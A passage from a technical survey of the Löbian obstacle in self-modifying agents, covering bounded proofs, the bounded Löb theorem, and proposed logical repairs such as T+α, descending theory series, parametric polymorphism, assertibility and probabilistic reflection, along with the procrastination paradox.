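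The parent doesn't have to search for the shorter proof either. According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), a program can write out proofs of Con_T(n) in polynomial time, and even the weak theory S¹₂ proves that the program succeeds for every n. So a parent that could never simulate the limited successor may still be able to certify it.

For a large enough n, even the shortest proof is too long to write down. In a 2018 mailing-list discussion, Timothy Chow considered the statement that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, cited the bound n/(log n)² in reply. If we again ignore the constant, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰⁰/1000², or about 10²⁹⁵ symbols. If PA is consistent, it proves Chow's statement, but no physical parent could write down the proof.

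### Can a parent trust a successor with the same limit?

Suppose that A0 acts only on proofs of up to n symbols, and that A1 has a limit of its own. A1 then needs a limited version of the trust step: if T proves Safe(b) in at most n symbols, then Safe(b). T always proves this for any fixed action b and fixed n. If a proof of Safe(b) exists within the limit, T proves Safe(b), and the trust step follows. If none exists, T proves that by a check of every string of up to n symbols, and the trust step holds because its condition is false. The limit therefore removes the independence, but A1 still has to spend computation on the proof.

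Where a finite calculation can check Safe(b), A1 only has to assume that T is consistent, as in Weaver's example of the overlong proof. When proof length is limited, Con_T(m) is enough, where m is slightly larger than n to leave room for a refutation of Safe(b). By Pudlák's upper bound, A1 can then trust A0 if A1's limit is a suitable polynomial in n.

A1 cannot use this route if its limit is far below A0's. If A0's limit is 10¹² symbols, the improved lower bound for A1 is about 6 × 10⁸ symbols, again ignoring the constant. A1 may still find a shorter certificate that doesn't use Con_T(m), for example if A0 checks its sums and products directly.

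In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that read each other's code and act on proofs of limited length. They report that, to their knowledge, it is an open question whether Con_T(n) has a proof of about n symbols, which is the case where the two limits are about equal.

A proof search can fail even when its outcome has no proof within the same length limit. For example, a program might search for a proof, of up to k symbols, that it will output D. It outputs C if it finds one and D if it doesn't. If it found a proof, it would output C, and the system would have proved a false statement, which cannot happen in a sound system. So the search fails and the program outputs D, but no proof that it outputs D fits within k symbols.

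If a certificate must be longer than the proofs it covers, the limit on proof length shrinks with each successor. Suppose it must be ten times as long. A parent with a limit of 10¹² symbols can then approve a successor with a limit of 10¹¹, which can approve one with a limit of 10¹⁰. After twelve handovers the limit is a single symbol. The chain of ever weaker theories has the same defect, except that these agents lose proof length instead of axioms.

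The successor may also use a stronger theory than its parent. If A0 reasons in T + Con(T) with a limit of n symbols, and that theory is consistent, T can still prove for each n that A0's theory has no contradiction within the limit. Pudlák conjectures that the lengths of these proofs are not polynomial in n. A proof of the conjecture would also settle whether P ≠ NP, so it is unlikely to come soon. According to *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018), similar conjectures imply that if someone accepts only a weak system and wants reassurance about PA, every proof they could read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof.

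For some extensions, however, the proofs are short. *Slow consistency* is a weakened form of Con(PA) that PA still cannot prove. In *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), Freund and Pakhomov show that PA has polynomial-length proofs that PA plus slow consistency has no contradiction of up to n symbols. A parent that reasons in PA could therefore give a polynomial-length proof that this stronger theory is consistent for a successor limited to proofs of at most n symbols, but it could not prove the theory consistent without that limit.

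### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

A1 might hope to find one argument that covers every limit, rather than working through each separately. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows when this is possible. Let □ₖφ mean "T proves φ in at most k symbols", let p(k) be a claim about the number k, and let f be a computable function.

**Bounded Löb theorem.** Suppose T proves "for every k, if □_f(k) p(k), then p(k)", and f grows fast enough. Then there is a K such that T proves "for every k > K, p(k)".

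If A1 could prove the limited trust step for a given action and every limit at once, T would prove that the action is safe for every limit above some threshold. As with the original theorem, A1 gets general trust only where T could prove the claim anyway.

Critch's proof follows the usual one but adds up the length of each step, so it needs assumptions about what proofs cost:

- T can represent every computable function.
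- T can write the number k in about log k symbols.
- Proofs can introduce abbreviations for long expressions.
- There is a computable function E such that whenever T proves φ in ℓ symbols, T can prove that it has done so in E(ℓ) symbols. T must also be able to prove the corresponding implication for every ℓ.

"Fast enough" then means that f(k) grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E(ℓ) to be roughly proportional to ℓ in practical systems, because a program can check each step of a well-indexed proof by comparing strings. In that case f only has to grow faster than log k.

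Duclaux and colleagues replace the assumption of proportional cost with a theorem. Working in PA with two extra symbols for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", they prove that a polynomial of degree 16 is enough for E. They do not use abbreviations. The proof assistant Lean 4 checked the result. The cost bound accounts for about 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines of their formalisation, most of which AI agents wrote.

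The weaker bound is enough because the argument applies E only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any fixed power of log k is much smaller than k once k is large enough. The k required can be very large. If we set all the constants to 1, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays above k until k reaches about 3 × 10³². The true exponent may be much lower, since 16 is only what Duclaux and colleagues could prove. Still, a parent cannot tell from the theorem whether its own limit is large enough.

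Critch wanted the theorem for a different kind of trust, between players in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program called FairBotₖ reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent will cooperate with it.

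Two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate with each other when k is large, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. Let p(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". If T proves p(k) within k symbols, the search succeeds and the program cooperates, so T can prove "if □ₖp(k), then p(k)" from the code. By the bounded Löb theorem, T therefore proves p(k) for every large k. Critch extends this to programs with different code and different limits, as long as both limits are large and each program searches somewhat further when its opponent's code is longer. A program can thus prove that an opponent with a much larger limit will cooperate.

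Critch's theorem doesn't solve A1's problem, although *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* describes it as a solution to the Löbian obstacle. The argument works for FairBot because finding a proof of cooperation makes the program cooperate, so the proof helps to make its own conclusion true. A proof that writing 3 and 5 is safe would not make 3 × 5 equal 12. Duclaux and colleagues similarly distinguish self-fulfilling claims, which can have a proof within the limit that the programs use, from claims that a search fails, which can require a consistency proof of unknown length.

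### Axioms that shorten existing proofs

Proving Chow's statement in PA takes about 10²⁹⁵ symbols, but the statement becomes easy to prove if we add Con(PA) as an axiom. Con(PA) rules out contradictions of every length, so we only have to substitute 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for the length. Pudlák notes that a proof of this type has a length of about log n, which here is roughly a thousand binary digits plus a fixed number of other symbols.

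Cavagnetto's *The Lengths of Proofs* traces these results to a speed-up theorem that Gödel announced in 1936. The shortening can be more extreme than in Chow's example. If T does not prove a sentence α, then no computable function bounds how much adding α as an axiom can shorten the proofs of sentences that T already proves.

To see why, suppose that f is such a limit. Then whenever T proves a sentence that T + α proves in ℓ symbols, T has a proof of at most f(ℓ) symbols. Since α is an axiom of T + α, that theory proves "α or φ" for any sentence φ in ℓ symbols, where ℓ is only slightly more than the length of "α or φ". T proves "α or φ" exactly if T + ¬α proves φ. A program could therefore decide whether T + ¬α proves φ by checking T's proofs of "α or φ" up to length f(ℓ). But T + ¬α is consistent, because T doesn't prove α, and no program can decide which sentences a consistent theory containing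 PA proves. So f cannot exist.

As with Weaver's overlong proof, the fact that a new axiom helps to prove a statement is not evidence that the statement is independent. Adding Con(T) allows a proof for the unlimited successor, where T has none, and a shorter proof for the limited successor, where T already has a long one. In both cases the parent sees years of failed search, followed by a new axiom and a proof of a page or two.

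An axiom about consistency doesn't shorten every long proof, though. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. A successor might try all 256-bit inputs, of which there are about 10⁷⁷, and pull its lever if any output is all zeros. If one of them gives all zeros, that input provides a short proof of harm. If none does, nobody knows a proof of safety much shorter than checking every case, and Con(T) has no obvious bearing on the question. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) treats the outputs as independent random strings, which makes it easy to estimate a probability of about 63% that such an input exists but doesn't prove whether one does.

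### Predictors that are too strong to certify

In the examples so far, independence has had little to do with the successor's capability. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* describes a case where the two go together. A predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next symbol. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is n-strong if it learns every sequence of complexity at most n.

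An n-strong predictor exists for every n. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that generate infinite sequences. The predictor has h built in. To guess symbol k + 1, it runs all the programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced k + 1 symbols. It then copies the next symbol from one whose output matches the first k symbols of the sequence. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that generate infinite sequences produce k + 1 symbols, and eventually only the right sequence matches. The predictor needs about n bits, most of them to store h.

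For any predictor, there is a program that runs it and always writes the opposite of its guess. The predictor gets every symbol of the resulting sequence wrong, yet the program is only slightly longer than the predictor. So every n-strong predictor has a complexity of at least n, minus a constant.

Legg's incompleteness theorem follows from comparing program lengths. Suppose T is sound and proves that some predictor is n-strong. A program that contains n and the axioms of T can list T's proofs until it finds such a predictor, and then run it. The program needs a fixed number of bits for T and little more than log₂ n bits for n. But it behaves as an n-strong predictor, so it needs about n bits, which is impossible once n is large enough. For such n, n-strong predictors exist, but T cannot prove that any particular one is n-strong. Since T is sound, it cannot refute a true statement that a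 predictor is n-strong either, so these statements are independent of T.

The threshold depends on how compactly a program can list T's proofs. It probably need not be very high, since the 215-state machine that searches the proofs of ZF has a table that fits into about 540 bytes.

The parent has enough computation to predict each guess of a strong predictor by running it. It may not know the number h that the predictor contains, but it isn't missing an observation, because arithmetic alone determines h and no sensor shows it. If someone added the correct value of h to T as an axiom, T could prove that the predictor is n-strong. The parent could also write out 2ⁿ⁺¹ candidates, one for each possible value of h, and prove that at least one is n-strong without being able to prove which.

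Legg's theorem therefore links superior ability to independence only for unbounded claims. The claim that a predictor makes at most 50 mistakes in the first million symbols of each sequence on a given list is finite, so T can prove or disprove it. For a practical successor with a fixed task, verification again depends on how long the proof is.

### Does the limited successor need a third category?

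Independence and missing computation remain distinct even when the successor is limited. For a given claim and a given T, a proof either exists or it doesn't, and a proof of 10²⁹⁵ symbols still counts as existing. When a proof exists but is too long, however, what the parent should do depends on how much computation it lacks. If it is short by a factor of ten, it can wait for a faster computer. If it is short by a factor of 10²⁷⁰, it should think about new axioms, just as it would if the claim were independent.

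The two causes are also connected. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) derives Gödel's second theorem from the lower bound on finite consistency proofs. If T proved Con_T(n) for all n, each instance would follow by substitution in about log n symbols. For large n this is less than the lower bound of n^ε, so T cannot prove the general statement. Similarly, for any claim with a limit n, if the shortest proofs of its instances grow faster than log n, T cannot prove the version without the limit.

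The converse is less certain. The logician Georg Kreisel conjectured that if PA proves each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on within some fixed number of steps, then PA also proves "for every n, A(n)". Cavagnetto surveys attempts to prove this conjecture. If Kreisel was right, then whenever PA can prove every instance but not the general claim, no fixed number of steps is enough to prove all the instances.

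When the proof of a finite claim is too long, the parent can use this connection by removing the claim's limit and testing whether the result is independent of T. If T proves the unlimited claim, that proof covers every limit with little added length. If the unlimited claim is independent because it implies Con(T), an axiom that proves it will also shorten the proofs of the limited versions. The claim about the SHA-256 successor has no limit to remove because it already covers all 10⁷⁷ possible inputs, so the parent has to find a better argument or check every input.

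## Repairs for independence

A parent that needs the general trust step, "if T proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)", has to change its own theory, its successor's theory or its rule for acting. None of these changes makes the parent's computer faster or gives it access to the successor's inputs. If one of them lets the parent approve a successor it still cannot predict, the parent couldn't approve it before because it lacked a premise or a rule of reasoning. This conclusion is less certain for a bounded claim, because a new axiom may only have shortened an existing proof.

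The work of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff and of Weaver suggests four requirements for a complete repair:

- Indefinite tiling: every parent can approve a successor, without limit, and the successors' mathematics never falls below a fixed level.
- Coherent quantified belief: an agent that proves "for every n, T proves A(n)" can act as if it had proved "for every n, A(n)".
- Reflective trust: an agent that proves that it could prove A can act on A without writing out the proof.
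- Naturalistic trust: an agent can act on another machine's report of a proof if that machine reasons in the same theory.

If T could prove its own soundness, all four would follow, but then T would be inconsistent. Each repair therefore provides something weaker than a proof of soundness.

### A stronger theory for the parent

The simplest repair, T+α, uses a chain of theories in which T₀ is ZFC and each later theory adds the assumption that the one before it is sound. The ordinal α is the parent's level in the chain. The designers decide how many handovers they need. For seven, they start the parent at T₇, where it can approve a successor that uses T₆.

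The added axioms require little extra faith. Anyone who thinks that ZFC proves only truths has reason to accept T₁, and by the same reasoning T₂. Fallenstein and Soares note that every Tₙ is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add the axiom that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite set so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists. Set theorists usually make the same assumption to prove ZFC consistent.

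The chain always ends, even if it starts at an infinite level, which only delays the choice of a finite one. A chain that starts with a parent at level ω + 3 can have three handovers before an agent at level ω has to pick a finite level for its successor.

The other three requirements are met only for weaker theories. A parent that uses T₇ can act at once when an assistant that uses T₆ reports a proof. If the assistant also uses T₇, the parent must still check the proof line by line.

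The repair also depends on what the parent compares its successor with. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. If the machine carries on, it keeps its present theory, which it cannot prove consistent. An inconsistent theory could prove anything, so the machine might happen to approve the best possible action. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is. Giving the successor a weaker theory doesn't help, because the difficulty lies in what the machine can prove about its present self. A parent avoids the problem if it compares its successor with a simple fixed action, such as doing nothing.

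### A chain with no last theory

Ordinals force the chain to end, so Herreshoff looked for theories that descend without them. The result is an infinite series T−0, T−1, T−2 and so on. Each T−n consists of PA and the following extra axioms, one for each formula φ:

if n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then whenever T−(n+1) proves φ, φ is true.

Gödel's coding allows the theories to refer to one another. For any particular n, calculation in PA can settle whether n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, no n does, so T−n proves everything needed to trust T−(n+1). A parent that uses T−0 can then certify the solver of the insoluble puzzle if the solver uses T−1. The solver can build a successor that uses T−2, and the sequence can continue indefinitely. Every theory in the sequence is at least as strong as PA.

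The odd condition about ZFC makes it possible to prove the series consistent. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives the proof for a closely related series, and it carries over:

1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest code of a contradiction. The condition fails for n, so the extra axioms of T−n say nothing, and T−n proves only what PA proves. ZFC knows that PA is sound.
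2. T−(n−1) adds only the soundness of T−n, which is true, so T−(n−1) is sound too. The same argument works back to T−0.
3. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T−0 is consistent", and therefore also "if T−0 is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".
4. Now suppose that T−0 really is inconsistent. ZFC can verify the contradiction by calculation, so by line 3 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent.

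If ZFC is consistent, so are T−0 and all the later theories. If T−(n+1) had a contradiction, T−n would prove both that it does and that it doesn't, so T−n would be inconsistent too. The same argument applies to each earlier theory, back to T−0.

Consistency is not soundness, however, and these theories all prove something false. Let φ be the sentence "ZFC has a contradiction". Löb's theorem shows that every T−n proves φ:

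1. For every n, T−n proves "if T−(n+1) proves φ, then φ". If n is not the code of a contradiction in ZFC, this is one of the extra axioms. If it is, φ is true and a calculation proves it.
2. Let χ be "for every n, T−n proves φ", and suppose that PA proves χ. Then each T−n proves that T−(n+1) proves φ. By line 1, each T−n proves φ, so χ is true.
3. PA can carry out this argument itself, so PA proves "if PA proves χ, then χ". By Löb's theorem, PA proves χ. Since PA is sound, χ is true.

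An agent in this series thus believes that the series ends at a later point, at a contradiction in ZFC that nobody will ever reach. If we dropped the condition about ZFC, the same argument with 0 ≠ 0 in place of φ would show that every theory in the series is inconsistent.

The harm from the false belief depends on what the certificate claims. If a claim of the form "no run of any length does harm" is false, some finite run shows it, and T−n can verify that run. A consistent T−n therefore never proves a false claim of this kind. But it does prove some false claims that something will eventually happen. Suppose a successor opens a valve and will close it only when it finds a contradiction in ZFC. A parent in T−0 can prove that the valve will close, so it would approve a successor that leaves the valve open forever.

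A better condition would not remove this defect. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about every infinite series of theories that extend PA and each prove the next one sound. All the theories in such a series have only nonstandard models. A model of a theory is a structure in which its axioms are true, and a nonstandard model of arithmetic contains extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). So none of these theories is true of the ordinary numbers.

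Fallenstein avoids the theorem by giving each theory an axiom that states only that the next theory is consistent, subject to the same condition about ZFC. This version came out of work with Paul Christiano. The axiom is the only one that each theory adds to PA, and it is true if ZFC is consistent, so in that case the theories are sound.

PA can prove, by the same reasoning as above, that a consistent theory containing PA proves no false "never" claims. A parent that knows the next theory is consistent can therefore accept every "never" claim that the theory proves. Fallenstein's example is the goal "do not destroy the world", where a limited computation can check whether the world has survived up to any given time.

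The false belief about ZFC does not recur in this series. That belief was a claim that a search eventually succeeds, and a parent that knows only that the next theory is consistent has no reason to accept such claims.

Each handover still loses some proving power, because the parent's theory proves its successor's theory consistent, while the successor's theory cannot prove its own consistency. But Fallenstein shows that from some point on, all the theories in the series have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure that compares theories by the infinite orderings they can justify. Fallenstein conjectures that every theory in the series has the same ordinal as PA.

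PA can't prove that every theory in the series proves the next one consistent, because if it could, a Löbian argument like the one above would make T−0 inconsistent. A parent can confirm by calculation that any particular handover, such as the thousandth, will go through, but it has no proof that they all will.

### Safe for κ steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains another repair, Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, in which parent and successor can use exactly the same theory. We add to PA a new symbol κ, which stands for a whole number that the axioms never specify. Call the result Tκ. For each formula φ it has the axiom:

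if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The agent trusts its own theory, but each use of that trust lowers κ by one. The certificate therefore changes, and an agent acts only when it has proved "no harm will occur in the next κ steps".

Suppose the handover takes one step, and the parent can prove that this step is harmless. The parent proves from the successor's code that the successor acts only if Tκ proves that its action is safe for κ steps. If κ > 0, the axiom turns this into "safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover", and adding the handover step gives κ steps. If κ = 0, the parent has nothing to prove, since no harm can occur in zero steps. So the parent proves that building the successor is safe for κ steps, as its own rule requires. The successor uses the same theory and the same rule, so it can approve its own successor by the same argument.

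We can show that Tκ is consistent by giving κ a value. If κ is 0, the new axioms impose no condition, so everything Tκ proves is true. If κ is 1, the axioms mean that whatever Tκ proves is true for κ = 0, which we have just shown. So everything Tκ proves is also true for κ = 1, and the same reasoning extends to every whole number.

This argument also lets the designers conclude from a certificate that an action is safe forever. If Tκ proves that the action is safe for κ steps, then it is safe for 0 steps, 1 step, 2 steps and so on. The agent cannot reach this conclusion itself, because it would need the soundness of Tκ for every value of κ.

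Unlike the T−n series, Tκ proves no false sentences of ordinary arithmetic, but it meets the other three requirements only in part. If an assistant that uses Tκ reports a proof of A, where A does not mention κ, the parent can infer only "if κ > 0, then A". This may be enough for a safety claim, since the claim is empty when κ is 0. If the assistant instead reports that a second assistant has proved A, the parent can reach the same conclusion by using the axiom twice, because neither A nor "Tκ proves A" mentions κ.

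### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's repair changes what the parent may act on, but the parent still cannot prove that its theory is sound. The enlarged theory, V, adds the predicate "is assertible", which holds of a sentence when some argument gives a perfect rational justification for it. As(A) means "A is assertible".

For most logical operations, the axioms relate the assertibility of a statement to that of its parts. "A and B" is assertible if and only if both parts are. "For every n, A(n)" is assertible if and only if each A(n) is. If A and "if A, then B" are both assertible, so is B. Another axiom, which Weaver calls capture, is "if A, then As(A)".

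V does not contain the converse, "if As(A), then A", which Weaver calls release. Accepting release would mean accepting every justification as valid, including those that rely on release itself, which Weaver regards as circular. For related reasons, V also omits the assumption that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

Omitting release blocks a proof of a contradiction from the sentence L, "L is not assertible". Suppose L holds. Then L is assertible by capture, which contradicts L, so V proves "not L". With release, V could also prove L. If L were assertible, it would be true by release, but V has already refuted L. So L is not assertible, which is L itself.

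V can now prove that everything it proves is assertible, which is a substitute for proving its own soundness. V's axioms are assertible, and each step of a proof leads from assertible sentences to assertible sentences. Weaver adds the box rule, under which a machine that may perform an action after proving A may also perform it after proving As(A).

The machine can then act on an assistant's report that V proves A, or on its own proof that an overlong proof of A exists, because either gives As(A). If it has proved "for every n, V proves A(n)", it obtains As(A(n)) for every n, and from that As("for every n, A(n)"). It can also act on "either A, or V proves A". A gives As(A) by capture, and "V proves A" gives As(A) because everything V proves is assertible.

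Suppose the successor that searches for contradictions looks through the proofs of V. V cannot prove that the lever stays where it is, but it does prove that this is assertible, because it proves that its own consistency is assertible. The box rule therefore allows the parent to switch on a harmless machine that it would otherwise have to reject, although the parent has learned nothing new about the machine's later steps.

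The rule's reliability depends on the theory we start from. Weaver proves that if this theory is sound, V never proves As(A) for any false sentence A of arithmetic. Consistency alone is not enough. Suppose we start from U, which adds "PA is inconsistent" to PA. V then proves that V proves 0 ≠ 0, so it proves As(0 ≠ 0). It follows that every sentence is assertible, and the box rule permits every action. The designers must therefore check that the starting theory is sound before they install the rule, because the machine cannot check this itself.

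Handing over the power to act is harder than accepting a report. If A0 acts only on proofs of Safe(b), A1 can prove that A0's actions are assertibly safe. A1's parent, A2, can then prove only that it is assertible that they are assertibly safe. Each agent must therefore be allowed to act on proofs with one more As than its successor needs, so any fixed limit allows only finitely many handovers, as in the T+α chain.

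Weaver offers two repairs. One is to let the successor think but not act, so that the parent only has to accept its reports. The other adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … to the theory, with axioms that make each constant exactly one greater than the next. Agent number i may act on a proof that its goal is assertible κᵢ times over. No ordinary whole numbers can satisfy all these axioms, since the list would have to decrease forever. But any single proof uses only finitely many of the axioms, and large enough numbers satisfy those, so the axioms don't create a contradiction. All the agents use the same theory, and Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. Weaver concedes that the construction is nonstandard and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution.

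### Probabilities instead of proofs

A parent might also stop requiring certainty. Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although Armstrong did not prove that such agents tile.

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and colleagues (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, describe an agent that assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences about P. The probabilities are coherent, so provable sentences get probability 1 and provably equivalent sentences get equal probabilities. They also satisfy a reflection principle:

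if a < P(φ) < b, then the agent assigns probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b".

To see how this handles self-reference, let D be the sentence "you assign me a probability below 30%", addressed to the agent.

- If P(D) is below 30%, the agent is certain that it is. But that is what D says, so P(D) is 100%, a contradiction.
- If P(D) is above 30%, the agent is certain that it is. Then it is certain that D is false, so P(D) is 0%, another contradiction.

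So P(D) is exactly 30%. The agent is certain that this probability lies between 29.9% and 30.1%, or in any narrower range around 30%. But it gives only a 30% probability to the value being below 30%, and 70% to its being 30% or more. The principle requires certainty only about ranges with the true value strictly inside them, so the agent never has to decide whether the value is below 30%. A sentence that would be a paradox for an agent with a definition of truth leaves this agent only slightly uncertain about its own probabilities. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable probabilities exist for all sentences at once.

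One drawback is that no program can compute these probabilities. A program that did could also produce a complete and consistent extension of PA, which is impossible. Logical induction, a later method, gives up some of this ideal so that a program can compute its probabilities.

The agent also cannot be certain that it satisfies the reflection principle. Let E be the sentence "the agent assigns E a probability below 100%". If P(E) were below 100%, the agent would be certain of this, and therefore of E, which would make P(E) 100%. So P(E) must be 100%, which means the agent is certain that P(E) is below 100%, and this is false. If the agent were also certain that its probabilities are coherent and obey the reflection principle, it could follow the same reasoning and become certain that P(E) is 100%, which contradicts its certainty about E.

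This limits what a parent can conclude about a successor that assigns the same probabilities. The parent may know the probability of each individual sentence to within any margin of error. But to approve the successor without knowing its actions, it needs a statement about all the probabilities together, which the reflection principle does not supply. The 2013 work therefore shows that an agent can describe its own probabilities almost perfectly, but not that it can hand over to copies of itself indefinitely.

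### Giving up introspection

The repairs so far keep the three conditions that lead to Löb's theorem and avoid full trust in T. Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* instead removes one of the conditions. In these logics, an agent that knows φ need not know that it knows φ, and an agent that doesn't know φ need not know that it doesn't. The same goes for belief.

Ahrenbach keeps the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true and the rule that it knows everything provable, but replaces introspection with a weaker link between belief and knowledge. In one logic, the agent believes φ only if it considers it possible that it knows φ. In a still weaker logic, it believes φ only if what it knows does not rule out that it knows φ. Ahrenbach considers this a realistic description of people, who have incomplete information about what they know.

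The change blocks the usual proof of Löb's theorem, but a different self-referential sentence still causes a contradiction. Let d be "the agent does not know d".

1. Suppose that the agent knows d. Since knowledge is true, d holds, so the agent doesn't know d. This is a contradiction, so the agent doesn't know d.
2. That is what d says, so we have proved d.
3. The agent knows everything provable, so it knows d, which contradicts line 1.

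Philosophers call this the knower paradox. It uses only the two principles that Ahrenbach keeps, and neither form of introspection. The logics are safe for agents that cannot express such sentences, but so are S4 and S5, and Ahrenbach wrote the paper for agents that can.

A parent that reasons in T couldn't adopt this repair in any case. Introspection corresponds to axiom 4, "if T proves φ, then T proves that T proves φ". This axiom follows from T's ability to check proofs, which every theory at least as strong as PA has, so the agent has introspection even if nobody programs it in.

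### Trusting successors too much

A repair that gives the parent a full trust step can bring back the procrastination paradox. In this paradox, an agent wants a button to be pressed but doesn't care when or by whom. It presses the button unless it finds a proof that it can wait, and it ends up leaving the job to its later self forever.

The paradox can arise even in consistent theories, such as the T−n series. Suppose each agent n reasons in T−n. Agent n knows that agent n + 1 will either press the button or have a proof in T−(n+1) that someone will press it later. Since T−n proves that T−(n+1) is sound, agent n can prove that the button gets pressed in either case, so it waits. Every other agent waits for the same reason, so no one presses the button. The conclusion that someone will press it is therefore false, as the Procrastination Theorem leads us to expect.

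Weaver's constants have the same weakness. The parent may activate a successor once it proves that the successor acts only on suitable proofs and will do something. Activating another successor counts as doing something, so every agent may activate the next, and none ever has to achieve the goal.

The procrastination paradox does not depend on proofs either. Fallenstein and Soares report that the probabilistic system of Christiano and colleagues is subject to almost the same paradox. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* derives a version for agents that consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probabilities of programs' outputs, even for programs that consult the oracle.

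In that version, an agent must press the button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will. Otherwise it may press or not. Suppose the oracle gave a probability below 1 that agent 5 or a later agent presses. The probability for agent 6 or later would then also be below 1, so agent 5 would have to press, which would make the first probability 1. So for every agent, the oracle must give probability 1 that it or a later agent presses. But this doesn't require any particular agent to press, so the oracle can also answer that each individual agent does not press, and its answers will still be consistent with each other.

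#### Replies to the paradox

A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* attributes the error to a missing base case. Each agent relies on the next to press the button, but there is no last agent that has to press it. If the line of successors has to end, because the universe is finite or the first agent set a limit, an agent eventually presses the button.

In the T+α chain, an agent at T₇ can wait, and so can its successor at T₆, but the agent at T₀ has no trust step and presses the button. But this chain cannot tile indefinitely. The guarantee that the button eventually gets pressed can also be of little use, because a parent at level one million may put off an urgent task for a million steps.

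Discounting, under which later rewards count for less, is another possible reply. Suppose the button pays 1 unit per step once someone presses it, and each step counts half as much as the one before. Pressing now is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units, 1 of which comes in the first step. An agent that waits for two steps has earned nothing and can earn at most ½ from then on. A short calculation therefore refutes the claim that waiting forever is as good as pressing now, whereas no finite calculation refutes the claim that someone will press the button eventually.

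Fallenstein and Soares use this to extend Fallenstein's sound series beyond goals such as "do not destroy the world". They rewrite "the new action is at least as good as the fallback" as a condition on every pair of finite horizons. The reward the new action earns up to the first horizon, plus the most it could earn afterwards, must be at least the reward the fallback earns up to the second. If the discounted rewards are computable, each pair can be checked with a finite calculation. The rewritten claim is then that no pair ever fails the check, and the sound series can handle "never" claims of this kind.

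But discounting changes the goal. The discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* raises the question of whether, for some t, a wonderful civilisation that lasts t steps and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Discounting misrepresents the goal of anyone who answers no.

Other commenters doubt that the paradox matters, since many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems and real agents may never face one. One reply in the same discussion is that a person sees immediately that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it. A formal theory that doesn't capture this lacks some part of human reasoning, and designers have a reason to find out which part before they rely on the theory. The doubt still seems fair when the successor has a deadline, because "someone presses the button by noon on Friday" is a bounded claim and the last agent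 to act cannot pass the job on.

Parametric polymorphism avoids the paradox by making the agent overcautious. To justify waiting, the agent would have to prove that someone presses the button within κ steps. Since κ may be 0, it cannot prove this unless the button is pressed now, so it presses at once. But if it first had to walk to the button, it could not justify the walk either, because even a plan that is certain to get the button pressed tomorrow fails for κ = 0.

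### What each repair costs

Nobody has published this comparison, so the entries under the four requirements come from the arguments above. "Weaker theories" means that the agent can rely on proofs in the next weaker theory but not on proofs in its own.

| Repair | Indefinite tiling | Coherent quantified belief | Reflective trust | Naturalistic trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T+α | No | Weaker theories | Weaker theories | Weaker theories | The number of handovers is finite |
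| T−n | Yes | Weaker theories | Weaker theories | Weaker theories | A false belief that ZFC is inconsistent; endless procrastination |
| Fallenstein's sound series | Yes, for "never" goals | Weaker theories, "never" claims | Weaker theories, "never" claims | Weaker theories, "never" claims | No general trust in claims that something will eventually happen |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes, for safety over κ steps | Only if κ > 0 | Only if κ > 0 | Only if κ > 0 | Rejects plans that succeed only after a delay |
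| Weaver's assertibility | Only with the constants κᵢ | Yes, by the box rule | Yes, by the box rule | Yes, by the box rule | Designers must vouch for soundness; endless delegation with the constants |
| Probabilistic reflection | Not established | Not established | Approximate, one sentence at a time | Not established | No program can compute the probabilities; procrastination |
| Löb-safe logics | No | No | No | No | Gives up introspection and still allows the knower paradox |

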